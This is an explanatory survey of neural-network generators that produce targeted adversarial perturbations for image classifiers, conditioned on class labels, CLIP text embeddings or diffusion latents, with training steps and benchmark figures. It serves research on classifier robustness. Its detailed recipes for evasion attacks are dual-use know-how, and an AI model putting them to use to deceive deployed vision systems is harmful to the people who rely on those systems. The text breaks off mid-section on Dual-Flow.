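# Adversarial Example Generators Conditioned on Class Labels or on Target-Image Features

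## What is a targeted attack, and what does a perturbation generator do?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, and the change is called a perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the model's input but not the trained model. A person still sees the original subject in the altered picture.

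Many attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture through a series of small corrections. A perturbation generator is a second neural network that, once trained, produces a perturbation for any picture in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output).

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the class the attacker chose beforehand. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes, so 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to make the classifier VGG-16 label any picture "sea lion". A different classifier, ResNet-152, misclassified 35% of the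 altered pictures but labeled only 0.14% of them "sea lion".

The attacker also has to keep the change small. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the usual constraint is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left side stands for the largest change to any single pixel value and ε is the perturbation budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, follow common practice and set ε to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The constraint does not limit how many pixels change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, and the attacker may move every one of them by up to 6% of its range.

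Most attackers cannot inspect the model they want to fool. They build the attack on a surrogate, a model whose internals they have, and hope that it also fools the victim, the model on which they test it. An attack on the surrogate is white-box, and an attack on a model with unknown internals is black-box. Transferability is how often adversarial examples made with the surrogate also work on a different victim. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines targeted transfer as the case where the surrogate labels the clean image correctly and the perturbed image as the target class t, and the victim also labels the perturbed image as t. The success rate of a targeted attack is the share of perturbed images that the victim assigns to t. The survey also defines a "fooling rate" that counts only images that already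 fooled the surrogate, which usually gives a higher figure for the same attack.

### Features, class scores and cross-entropy

A classifier processes a picture in layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the one before into new numbers. The numbers at any layer before the last are the picture's features. The last layer combines them into one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, where the probability of class t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.

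A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and owl, might give a photograph of a cat the scores 3, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for a chosen class, is the negative natural logarithm of that class's probability, so it is 0.17 for "cat" and 3.17 for "owl". An untargeted attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy for "cat" and does not care which other class gains, while a targeted attacker who has picked "owl" tries to lower the cross-entropy for "owl". If a perturbation changes the scores to 1, 1 and 3, the probability of "owl" rises to 79%, its cross-entropy drops to 0.24, and the targeted attack succeeds.

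### Optimising each picture separately

The older way to lower that number is to work on one picture at a time. The attacker runs the picture through the surrogate, computes the gradient (how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel), moves every pixel one small step in the direction that lowers the loss, cuts back anything that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, write the step as

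x′ᵢ₊₁ = x′ᵢ − α · sign(∇J(x′ᵢ, t))

where J is the loss, α the step size, and the sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down.

Such attacks almost always work on the surrogate, but for years targeted ones rarely worked on other models. One of the leading teams in a 2017 contest built targeted attacks on single models with ten steps per picture, and its account appears in Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The attacks generally succeeded on the model used to build them. They also lowered the accuracy of other models, but almost never made those models predict the chosen class.

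Part of the trouble was that researchers usually stopped after at most 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks need far more steps than untargeted ones before their transferability levels off. They also found a fault in the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the target's raw score is p_t − 1, where p_t is the target's probability. In the example above, the gradient starts at −0.96, shrinks to −0.21 when "owl" reaches 79%, and is −0.01 at 99%. Many implementations add each new gradient to a running sum of earlier ones, so a gradient near zero barely changes the next step, and further steps achieve little. Their Logit attack drops softmax and raises the target's raw score directly, which keeps the gradient with respect to that score at −1 at every step.

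The other part is overfitting, much as a model overfits its training data. The attack uses one picture and one surrogate, and it can lower the loss by exploiting quirks of that pair that no other network shares. Yang and colleagues give this as the likely reason iterative attacks transfer poorly. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits the explanation. When they randomly resized and padded the picture before each step, so that the attack could not exploit any single arrangement of pixels, targeted transfer rose substantially. Smoothing the steps with momentum alone made little difference.

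*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mapped which regions of a perturbed picture contributed most to the target's score in different networks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its regions covered on average 38% of the important regions for ResNet-50 and 25% of those for Inception-v3. A perturbation can therefore fail to transfer because it puts strong evidence for "marmoset" in a part of the picture that has little effect on the victim's output. The paper's method attacks blocks of the picture separately as well as the whole, which raised the two figures to 65% and 50%. Success rates on the victims also rose.

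### What a trained generator saves

Yang and colleagues report that, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the Logit attack took about 3,900 milliseconds per picture and a generator took about 15. The Logit attack was slower because they ran it for 300 steps, each of which sends the picture forward through the surrogate and the gradient back. One step therefore took about 13 milliseconds, roughly as long as one pass through the generator. The 15 milliseconds leave out the time needed to train the generator, so it saves time overall only for an attacker with many pictures to alter.

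In the same experiment, C-GSP, the generator that Yang and colleagues propose, transferred to other networks much better than the Logit attack. The Logit attack reached the target in 99.6% of cases on the surrogate, Inception-v3, but in only 0.8% to 6.5% on six other ordinarily trained networks. C-GSP reached it in 93.4% of cases on the surrogate and 40.0% to 66.9% on the same six. A generator has to find something that works across thousands of training pictures, so it depends less on the quirks of any one picture.

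It would be a mistake to read those numbers as a general law, because Inception-v3 is a poor surrogate for iterative attacks. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues the Logit attack averaged 2.1% across four victims when it started from Inception-v3 and 38.6% when it started from ResNet-50. They then compared the two families directly, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten target classes:

| Attack | Kind | Average success on four victims |
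|---|---|---|
| Logit with the block method | iterative | 53.9% |
| Clean feature mixup with the block method | iterative | 75.5% |
| C-GSP | generator, ten classes in one network | 47.3% |
| TTP | generator, one network per class | 59.8% |

Clean feature mixup blends in features from other images during the optimisation. Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP) is a generator method from 2021. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best iterative attack also did better than the best generator, averaging 56.6% across the test models against 46.8%, though they warn that comparisons between families of attack can mislead. Generators are clearly faster. They also transferred better than the iterative attacks of 2021, but the best newer iterative attacks have matched or surpassed them.

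### How a generator is built and trained

The usual generator is an encoder-decoder. The encoder shrinks the picture into a smaller grid of features, and the decoder expands that grid back to the picture's size to produce the perturbation. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, tried two such designs, both borrowed from image-to-image translation. One was the U-Net, which links encoder layers directly to the matching decoder layers. The other, a ResNet generator with a stack of residual blocks in the middle, did better in most of their experiments. To keep the perturbation within the budget, they scaled the whole output to bring its largest value down to ε. They then added it to the picture and clipped any pixel outside the valid range.

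Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the training loop step by step. Their method, usually abbreviated CD-AP, has the generator output the altered picture directly, but the loop is otherwise typical:

1. Draw a small batch of ordinary pictures and pass them through the generator.
2. Force the results back inside the budget.
3. Feed the altered pictures to the surrogate, whose weights stay frozen, and compute the loss.
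4. Send the gradient back through the surrogate into the generator, and adjust the generator's weights only.

The loop repeats until the loss stops improving. The attacker can then discard the surrogate, because the generator runs without gradients.

Several papers call the frozen surrogate a "discriminator", a term from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Here, only the generator trains, while the surrogate stays fixed. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a true discriminator to assess whether the altered pictures looked natural, but got worse results.

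For a targeted attack, the loss in step 3 is the cross-entropy of the target class. Naseer and colleagues add a second term, the cross-entropy of the clean picture with its true label. As written, this term cannot affect what the generator learns, because the clean picture never passes through the generator and the surrogate is frozen. Only the target term trains the generator, so the training pictures need no labels and need not show the target class. The generator learns how the target class, such as an owl, should look entirely from the surrogate's gradients.

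### One network per class

Both of these early generators are trained for a single target class, which appears in the loss as a constant, so the trained network can push pictures only towards that class. Within this limit, they worked well in the white-box setting. Poursaeed and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen target classes against Inception-v3 with a budget of 10, and on average 89.1% of the altered pictures were classified as the intended class. When they used one fixed pattern for every picture, the average was 52.0%. The difference shows how much a generator gains from adapting its perturbation to each picture. Their transfer tests used untargeted patterns, so the 89.1% doesn't show how well a targeted one would work on an unfamiliar model.

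CD-AP and TTP need a separate network for each target class, which becomes a problem when there are many classes. Yang and colleagues had to train eight CD-AP networks to compare CD-AP with C-GSP on eight targets. Covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 networks, and each new surrogate would require training them again. Zeng and colleagues used four surrogates, so they would have needed 4,000 networks to run TTP on arbitrary targets. They called this computationally prohibitive and instead used ten networks that TTP's developers had released.

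A single-target generator computes a perturbation from the picture alone, G(x). A conditional generator also takes a description of the target, c, and computes G(x, c). During training, c changes from picture to picture and the loss changes with it, so one set of weights has to learn many targets. C-GSP used the class label as c and covered the eight classes with one network. The description can take other forms, and Wang and colleagues list a later generator that takes a picture of the target concept instead.

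### The target as an input and the target in the loss

The target of a conditional generator appears in both its conditioning input and its training loss. The conditioning input specifies which class the attacker wants, both during training and in use. The training loss measures how well a perturbation works and is used only during training.

A generator's conditioning input and its training loss can be chosen independently. Neither CD-AP nor TTP has a conditioning input, but CD-AP minimises the cross-entropy of a label, while TTP, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, makes the altered images match the distribution of real images from the target class. C-GSP takes a label as input and uses cross-entropy as its loss. One could also give a generator a photograph of an owl and train it only with the cross-entropy of "owl", or give it the label and train it to reproduce the features of owl photographs.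 Many papers change both the input and the loss, then credit the gain to the input. To test whether features from an example image specify a target better than a label does, one must compare generators that have the same surrogate and training loss and differ only in their input.

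## How does a generator take a class label as its target?

A class label is a position in a list, but a generator works on grids of numbers. Its designer has to turn the label into numbers and decide where the generator combines them with the numbers computed from the picture. Most designs start with a one-hot vector, which has one entry per class, set to 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. With the classes cat, dog and owl, the target "owl" becomes (0, 0, 1).

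The survey by Gu and colleagues groups MAN, CAG, GAP++ and C-GSP as class-conditional generators. Each trains one network for many targets, and they differ mainly in where they combine the label with the image.

### Where the label joins the picture

In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) built the Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN), which they describe as the first single network that can target any class of a classifier. They tried two ways of adding the class label between the encoder and the decoder, where the image is a stack of feature maps, each an H-by-W grid of numbers.

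One method was to concatenate the class label with the existing maps. The one-hot vector was copied to every position of the grid, so each class became an extra map, filled with ones for the target class and zeros for any other. A convolution then reduced the enlarged stack to its original depth. For ImageNet, this method adds 1,000 maps, 999 of which contain only zeros.

The alternative, recalibration, uses a small network of two fully connected layers to turn the one-hot vector t into one number per feature map:

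t′ = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ t))

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trainable weights, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the sigmoid function σ keeps each result between 0 and 1. MAN then multiplies each feature map by its corresponding result, so the label's only effect is to scale some maps down.

Concatenation transferred better on ImageNet, while recalibration did better in most tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Han and colleagues think the size of ImageNet's feature maps makes recalibration harder. But ImageNet also has more classes, and the difficulty may instead come from having to distinguish 1,000 targets only by damping feature maps.

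In training, each picture gets a random target class. The loss is the cross-entropy for that class plus a penalty on the Euclidean distance between the altered picture and the original. For testing, Han and colleagues scaled every perturbation to a root-mean-square change of 10 per pixel value. Individual pixel values can change by more than 10, so MAN's success rates are not directly comparable with those for a budget of 16.

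To cover ImageNet, MAN needed 280,000 training iterations and about 9 to 11 million parameters, whereas 1,000 single-target generators would have needed 120 million iterations and 7.8 billion parameters. Sharing a network may also help transfer. On CIFAR-10, with equal training, a multi-target MAN built on ResNet-32 fooled VGG-16 in 67.7% of cases, against 58.7% for a MAN trained on a single target. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between targets forces the network to learn more general features, and they take this result as proof. The result fits their conjecture, but it could also occur if more varied training of any sort reduced overfitting.

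Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *CAG*, moved the label to the very start of the network. Their Content-aware Adversarial Attack Generator (CAG) has a trainable table, called an embedding layer, with one sheet of numbers per class, each sheet as large as the picture. For every picture, CAG stacks four things:

- the colour channels
- the sheet for the true class
- the sheet for the target class
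- a class activation map, which is a heat map of the regions that count most towards the true class

A U-Net turns this stack into a perturbation. The loss combines cross-entropy on the target class with a penalty for shifting the heat map. The penalty keeps the perturbation on the object, where a defence cannot blur or replace pixels without damaging the evidence for the true class.

Each time CAG runs, the attacker needs the picture's true label and a classifier to compute the heat map, neither of which a CD-AP generator requires. At 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, the table would hold about 50 million numbers, several times as many as a whole MAN.

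The table does learn some similarities between classes. Phan and colleagues projected the ten CIFAR-10 sheets onto a plane before and after training. The sheets were scattered at random at first, but after 500 passes through the data, car lay near truck, horse near deer, and dog near cat. These similarities emerged from training against the classifier and were not given to the generator.

*GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead adds the label late in a generator extended from that of Poursaeed and colleagues. The label enters after the residual blocks, just before the layers that enlarge the features back to picture size, so most of the network processes the picture in the same way whatever the target is. GAP++ can also make untargeted attacks if the attacker supplies a vector of zeros in place of a label. Training pairs this vector with whichever class the classifier rates least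 likely.

Mao and colleagues tested GAP++ only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On MNIST, one GAP++ network hit five chosen digits about as often as five single-target networks did, but all the rates were between 11% and 14%. Mao and colleagues describe weak transferability as an unsolved problem.

### C-GSP step by step

C-GSP joins the label in the middle, as MAN does, but first compresses it. Yang and colleagues train it as follows:

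1. Draw 32 pictures and, independently, a random target class for each.
2. Write each target as a one-hot vector and pass it through the mapping network, a few fully connected layers followed by a normalisation layer. The result is a latent vector w of M numbers.
3. Pass the picture through the encoder to get N feature maps of H by W numbers.
4. Copy w to every position of that grid. This gives M more maps, each with a single value throughout, to stack on the N maps from the picture.
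5. Pass all N + M maps through the rest of the network, which ends in a decoder. Its raw output f has one number for each pixel value.
6. Squash f to fit the perturbation budget and add the result to the picture.
7. Feed the altered picture to the frozen surrogate, compute the cross-entropy of the target class, and adjust the generator and its mapping network to lower it.

Because of step 2, the number of label maps no longer has to equal the number of classes. A single generator still becomes less effective as it is given more target classes. To cover all of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues split the classes among 20 generators.

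Step 6 uses the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1:

δ = ε · tanh(f)

Suppose the decoder outputs 0.5 for one pixel value and the budget ε is 16. The hyperbolic tangent of 0.5 is about 0.462, so the change is 16 × 0.462, or about 7.4, and a pixel value of 120 becomes 127.4. An output of 3 gives a change of 15.9, and no output can change the value by more than 16.

CD-AP instead clips any change that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 16, raw changes of 20 and 40 both become 16, and the gradient for that pixel is zero, so training cannot correct the excess. With tanh, the gradient shrinks but does not vanish. A small increase in the value passed to tanh changes the pixel by 12.6 times that increase when the value is near 0.5, and by about 0.16 times when it is near 3. Poursaeed and colleagues rescaled the perturbation, but then one oversized value shrinks it everywhere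 else.

C-GSP also averages each pixel's change with those of its neighbours, both in training and in use, so the 7.4 in the example is the value before smoothing. Smoothing matters for judging label conditioning because Yang and colleagues attribute C-GSP's lead over CD-AP mainly to the tanh projection and to smoothing during training, neither of which depends on the label. A single-target generator could use both.

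The latent vector is the same at every position, so it contains no layout for the target. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, see this as a weakness. They found that C-GSP's perturbations for "barometer" lacked the pointer and the scale markings, while those for "fig" clustered towards the image's edges. They hypothesize that a one-dimensional label loses spatial detail.

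The label may not be the problem. A one-hot vector identifies its class completely, and everything else about the target comes from the generator's weights, which are trained through the surrogate's gradients. If the surrogate already classifies a dial without a pointer as "barometer", the cross-entropy loss does little to make the generator add the pointer.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues also suggests that the target's appearance comes from the surrogate. When they trained C-GSP on 50,000 comic-book pictures, it still had a targeted success rate of 60% to 63% against three victim models, compared with 73% to 82% after training on ImageNet photographs. Training on random noise gave poor results even on the surrogate. The generator seems to need varied training pictures, but not necessarily photographs like those it will later alter.

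### ESMA and the dense regions of a class

Cross-entropy loss falls with any change that makes the surrogate more confident in the target, including changes that exploit quirks of that one network. The Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA) tries to avoid this by moving images towards regions where different networks agree. Gao, Qi and colleagues designed ESMA (*Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, 2023) to address the weak transfer of targeted attacks and TTP's need for a separate generator per class.

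They argue that networks trained on the same data agree most where a class has many training samples close together. In a toy experiment, they drew 200 points from two overlapping clouds and trained three networks of different shapes on them. The networks' outputs differed least in the dense parts of the clouds. They also proved that if two networks' average outputs on the n nearby training samples of a class differ by at most γ, then their expected outputs in that neighbourhood differ by at most γ plus a term proportional to √(K/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of classes. This supports the claim that networks agree more closely where there are more nearby samples, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

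Measuring density directly is impractical for pictures, because points with so many coordinates lie far apart. As a stand-in, Gao and colleagues use "easy" samples, which are pictures for which a classifier has both a low loss and a small loss gradient when its training stops early. They reason that training lowers the loss fastest where many similar samples change the weights in the same direction.

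The direct evidence for this idea is modest. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues made 18 comparisons, using three iterative attacks between several pairs of networks. Aiming at easy samples beat aiming at random samples of the target class by about 1 to 3 percentage points, but it beat ordinary cross-entropy by less than 1 point in every comparison. They also checked whether ESMA moves pictures into denser regions. Of 450 test pictures, 268 lay in the upper half of the density scale before an attack with a budget of 16, and 283 did afterward.

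ESMA trains in two stages. The first gives each class an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for the class. Gao and colleagues average the surrogate's outputs over each class's images, then adjust the embeddings until the distances and angles between them resemble those between the averages. They then freeze the embeddings. Without this stage, training converged slowly and the embeddings of different classes tended to bunch together.

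In the second stage, ESMA trains the generator, a U-Net with residual blocks. A small network converts the embedding into one number per feature map, and each block adds these numbers to its maps. The loss measures how far the surrogate's outputs for the altered picture are from its outputs for an easy sample of the target class. The generator takes the target class as a label, so the attacker needs example pictures of that class only during training, to compute the loss.

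One ESMA network for ten classes has 4.4 million parameters, compared with 78 million for ten TTP networks. ESMA's attacks also transferred better than C-GSP's in the paper's tests, but the two methods differ in embedding, architecture and loss, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the improvement. When Gao and colleagues tested two parts of ESMA separately, removing the pre-trained embeddings weakened the attack considerably, and replacing easy samples with random ones weakened it noticeably.

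### Why a label cannot name an unknown class

Suppose a generator's first label layer has two outputs and three possible targets. Its weight matrix starts with random values:

| | cat | dog | owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Output 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Multiplying this matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column. The vector for "dog", (0, 1, 0), gives (−0.4, 0.7), and the vector for "owl" gives (0.3, −0.8).

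Suppose the attacker trains only on the targets cat and dog. The gradient for each weight is the gradient at its output multiplied by the label entry at its input. If the target is "dog" and the gradients at the two outputs are 0.5 and −0.2, the gradient for the dog column is (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient for every other column is zero. With a step size of 0.1, the dog column moves to (−0.45, 0.72). The owl column never changes during training, because its label entry is zero at every step.

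If the attacker then asks for "owl", the layer outputs (0.3, −0.8), the random numbers the owl column started with. The later layers will turn these numbers into some perturbation, perhaps one resembling the patterns for cats or dogs, but training has not connected them with owls. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would move the column towards zero without connecting it with owls.

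Even if the surrogate recognises owls well, this does not help, because no gradients reach the owl column. The generator's shared weights do receive gradients that involve owls, since raising the probability of "cat" or "dog" lowers that of "owl", but those gradients push pictures away from the owl class.

The same argument covers MAN, GAP++ and C-GSP, since in each of them the weights for an unused label entry only multiply zeros. CAG differs slightly because it uses one table for both true and target classes. If the training pictures include owls, training will change the owl sheet, but only as a description of pictures that already show an owl. A class missing from the list has no column, and adding one would add more random numbers.

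*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which proposes a generator without class embeddings, reports that existing multi-target attacks do overfit to their training classes.

The argument applies only partly to ESMA's embeddings. They come from the surrogate's outputs, so "owl" could have an informative vector before the generator had trained on any owl targets. The generator would still have to respond appropriately to a vector it had not been trained on. Gao and colleagues trained it on all ten classes they embedded, so their results don't show whether it would.

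## What changes when the label is replaced by a text embedding or a generated picture?

The name of a class carries more information than its position in a list. Models trained on captioned pictures associate the word "owl" with how owls look, and several newer generators use such associations to represent the target class. The attacker still supplies only a class name and needs no example photograph.

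CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The list for a piece of text is its text embedding, which a generator can take in place of a one-hot vector.

### CGNC and the prompt "a photo of a {class}"

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a generator given bare labels can learn about its target only from the surrogate's class scores. Their generator, CGNC, gets a description from CLIP as well. It works as follows:

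1. Put the class name into the prompt "a photo of a {class}" and pass it to CLIP's text encoder, which returns 512 numbers.
2. Reduce these to 16 numbers with a few fully connected layers, each followed by a normalisation layer.
3. Encode the picture into feature maps and stack the 16 numbers on them, copied to every position as in C-GSP.
4. Shrink the stack, add the 16 numbers again, and repeat this several times.
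5. Decode the result into a perturbation. Two cross-attention layers in the decoder bring in the original 512 numbers once more.
6. Squash the output with tanh to fit the budget, as C-GSP does.

The loss is the same cross-entropy as C-GSP's, and CLIP has no part in it.

Cross-attention is a way for one set of numbers to draw on another. Fang and colleagues write it as

Q = zW_q, K = eW_k, V = eW_v

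output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where z stands for the decoder's features, e for the text embedding, the three W's for matrices of trainable weights, and d for the length of a query. The queries Q normally choose among several keys K, and the softmax turns their choices into weights on the values V. But CGNC has only one embedding per prompt. If a picture attends to its own target's embedding alone, the softmax has a single entry, which is always 1, and the output is eW_v whatever the picture shows. The layer then does no selecting. It is a second entrance for the target's description, at full length and nearer the output.

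### What the embedding adds

Fang and colleagues trained versions of CGNC with one-hot labels in place of text, and with or without cross-attention. The surrogate was ResNet-152. These are the average success rates on four victims (VGG-16, GoogleNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201) for eight target classes:

| Target description | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 57.4% | 54.7% |
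| CLIP embedding | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Without cross-attention, replacing one-hot labels with CLIP text embeddings adds only 0.1 to 3.2 points, depending on the victim model, and a difference of 0.1 could easily come from chance in training. Adding cross-attention to the CLIP version brings another 3.7 to 7.9 points, but it made the one-hot version slightly worse, so cross-attention alone doesn't explain the gain. When both versions use cross-attention, replacing one-hot labels with text adds 8.8 to 12.8 points.

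With eight targets, a label-conditioned generator could compute anything that CGNC computes. A weight matrix with eight columns could store the eight CLIP embeddings, and multiplying it by a one-hot label would select the right one. The embedding must therefore help by making a good solution easier to find in training, perhaps because it starts with sensible similarities between classes, which had to be learned in CAG's table.

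How the network receives the embedding also matters a lot. When Fang and colleagues removed the layers that reduce 512 numbers to 16, the average fell to 53.2%, below both one-hot versions, even though the text was the same. Removing the repeated stacking in the encoder caused a smaller drop, between 0.5 and 7.4 points.

Roughly half of CGNC's advantage over C-GSP remains without text embeddings or cross-attention. On the three victim models for which both sets of figures exist, the complete CGNC beat C-GSP by 16 to 21 points, and a version with one-hot labels and no cross-attention beat it by 9 to 11. The rest of CGNC's network also differs from C-GSP's, and each training step uses augmented copies of the pictures. Either difference could explain the remaining advantage.

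There is little sign that outside knowledge of its targets lets a generator train on fewer pictures. With a quarter of the ImageNet training set, CGNC lost 35% of its average success on unfamiliar models and C-GSP lost 37%.

The embedding may be more useful when there are many targets, because similar classes can then share what the generator learns. CGNC led C-GSP by 14.7 points when one network covered 200 classes and ResNet-152 was the surrogate. Fang and colleagues report that five CGNC networks of 200 classes each did about as well across ImageNet as 20 C-GSP networks of 50 classes each. These comparisons are again between whole designs, so they are only weak evidence that the text embedding helps.

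Fang and colleagues note that the word "photo" in the prompt ties the description to the look of photographs, which may hurt transfer to models trained on stylised pictures. They suggest averaging the embeddings of many prompts, such as "a sculpture of a {class}", or learning the prompt by training.

### Masked fine-tuning for one class

An attacker who needs only one class can fix the prompt and train CGNC for a few more passes through the data. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this plain fine-tuning raised the average success rate on six victim models from 52.8% to 60.5%, but it lowered the rate for two of the eight classes, in one case from 51.1% to 42.7%.

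Fang and colleagues attribute this partly to perturbations that concentrate on a few regions of the picture. They therefore blank out random patches of the perturbation, with a mask ratio of 0.2, before the altered picture reaches the surrogate. The generator can no longer rely on any one region, so it has to spread evidence for the target across the picture.

With masking, the average rose to 70.0%, and only one class remained below its starting point. From ResNet-152, masked fine-tuning raised the average from 58.4% to 68.8%, about as large a gain as the text embedding achieved in its most favourable comparison. Neither masking nor fine-tuning gives the generator any new description of the target.

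This method needs a separate fine-tuned network for each class, so it has the same storage problem as single-target generators. It needs fewer training passes, though, because each class takes five extra passes instead of training from scratch. Fang and colleagues estimate that this saves more than 100 passes for eight classes.

### 2D-TGAF and a picture made from the class name

CGNC copies the same 16 numbers to every position, so its target description has no more spatial layout than C-GSP's. Liu and colleagues saw the same faults in both generators' perturbations, including the barometer without a pointer. Their generator, 2D-TGAF, conditions on an input much closer to a picture.

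2D-TGAF gets this from Stable Diffusion 2, a model that makes pictures from text. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels. *CAHS-Attack* (2025), which describes an attack on Stable Diffusion's prompts, explains that the text enters as a CLIP embedding and guides the denoising through cross-attention. The text input to 2D-TGAF is therefore much like CGNC's. The diffusion model adds what it has learned about how the object named in the text looks and how its parts fit together.

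2D-TGAF stops before the decoder and keeps the latent, which is four 64-by-64 grids, or 16,384 numbers in all. In the 2026 version, where the method is called TGAF, Liu and colleagues use the prompt "Photo of {class}, {description}". They run the diffusion model once for each target class before training and save the result, so the attack doesn't need the diffusion model afterwards.

A trainable layer shrinks the latent to the size of the picture's feature maps, a quarter of the picture's height and width. The network stacks the two and mixes them at each position. It then applies cross-attention, which here has multiple latent positions to select from, so each position in the picture can draw on different ones. The decoder, tanh step and cross-entropy loss follow C-GSP's design.

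Liu and colleagues save one latent per class, so the label "barometer" always maps to a latent of the same barometer in the same place. CAG's table also had one entry per class, but CAG learned them from the classifier, whereas 2D-TGAF takes its latents from a model that can generate a picture of the object.

### Do complete and plentiful target features drive transfer?

Liu and colleagues designed 2D-TGAF around the idea that a targeted perturbation adds features of the target to the picture, and that it transfers better if those features are complete (quality) and cover enough of the picture (quantity). For example, if the perturbation adds a barometer without a pointer, it might fool the surrogate but fail on a victim model that relies on the pointer.

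Their illustration uses a photograph of a trench coat and the classifier ResNet-152. When they covered the buttons, the classifier's top answer changed from "trench coat" to "lab coat", with a probability of 80%. When they added sea lion patterns instead, using more of them raised the probability of "sea lion" from 87% to 99%. These results make the claim plausible, but they come from one photograph and one classifier, and they don't measure transfer.

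They also measured both properties on 1,000 images. For quality, they compared the features of each perturbation with the average features of real pictures of the target, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. C-GSP, CGNC and TGAF all scored between 0.61 and 0.67. For quantity, they measured how much of the picture a heat map marked as important. Because the three generators differ in many other respects, comparing them can't show that either property causes transfer.

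To increase quantity, 2D-TGAF applies masking throughout training. It divides the perturbation into a three-by-three grid of randomly sized blocks and sets two of them, chosen at random, to zero. CGNC uses patches with a fixed size and position, and only during fine-tuning.

The ablations test the latent and the masking separately. Averaged over six victims, the success rates were:

| Generator | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
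|---|---|---|
| CGNC | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| 2D-TGAF with CLIP vectors in place of latents | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| 2D-TGAF with CGNC's masking | 59.7% | not reported |
| 2D-TGAF without masking | not reported | 60.0% |
| 2D-TGAF complete | 68.9% | 64.3% |

The latents add about 6 points with Inception-v3 as the source model and about 4 with ResNet-152, and they helped against every victim model, by 1.6 to 8.0 points. Masking adds at least as much. With ResNet-152, removing it lowers the result by the same 4 points as removing the latents. With Inception-v3, 2D-TGAF already led CGNC by about 10 points when both used CLIP vectors, so most of its lead there comes from parts of the design other than the latents.

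Liu and colleagues say the latents help because they are two-dimensional. That may be right, but a latent also contains far more numbers than a CLIP vector and comes from a model trained to generate images. Giving each class a fixed grid of random numbers would help to separate these explanations. If random grids did nearly as well, the barometer's shape in the latent would matter little.

Using a single generated picture is also risky because it shows only one of the ways a target can look. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) raises this objection to attacks on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. The attack generates several pictures of the target from text and steers the altered picture towards a weighted mixture of their embeddings. It optimises its perturbations and has no class-conditioned generator, but 2D-TGAF could use the same idea by storing several latents per class.

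### Dual-Flow and a diffusion model as the generator

In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) keep the text condition but replace the generator with an adapted Stable Diffusion, because they suspect that a small network lacks the capacity to handle many targets well. As usual in Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder embeds the prompt "a photo of a {class}", and the diffusion network receives the embedding through cross-attention.

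The method treats the change to a picture as movement over time. At each moment t, the network outputs a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which every number should change. Dual-Flow moves the picture in two stages, called flows:

1. The original Stable Diffusion model, with an empty prompt, moves the picture part of the way towards noise. It takes six steps, from t = 0 to t = 0.25.
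2. A fine-tuned copy, given the target's prompt, moves it back in six steps.
3. The attack clips any pixel that differs from the original by more than the budget.

Fine-tuning changes only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's existing weights. In the second flow, each step of length δ follows

x_{t−δ} = x_t − v(x_t, t, c) · δ

where c is the target's embedding. Training can't wait until the last step to find out whether the attack works, so at every step it estimates the finished picture by following the current velocity all the way to zero:

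x̂₀ = x_t − v(x_t, t, c) · t

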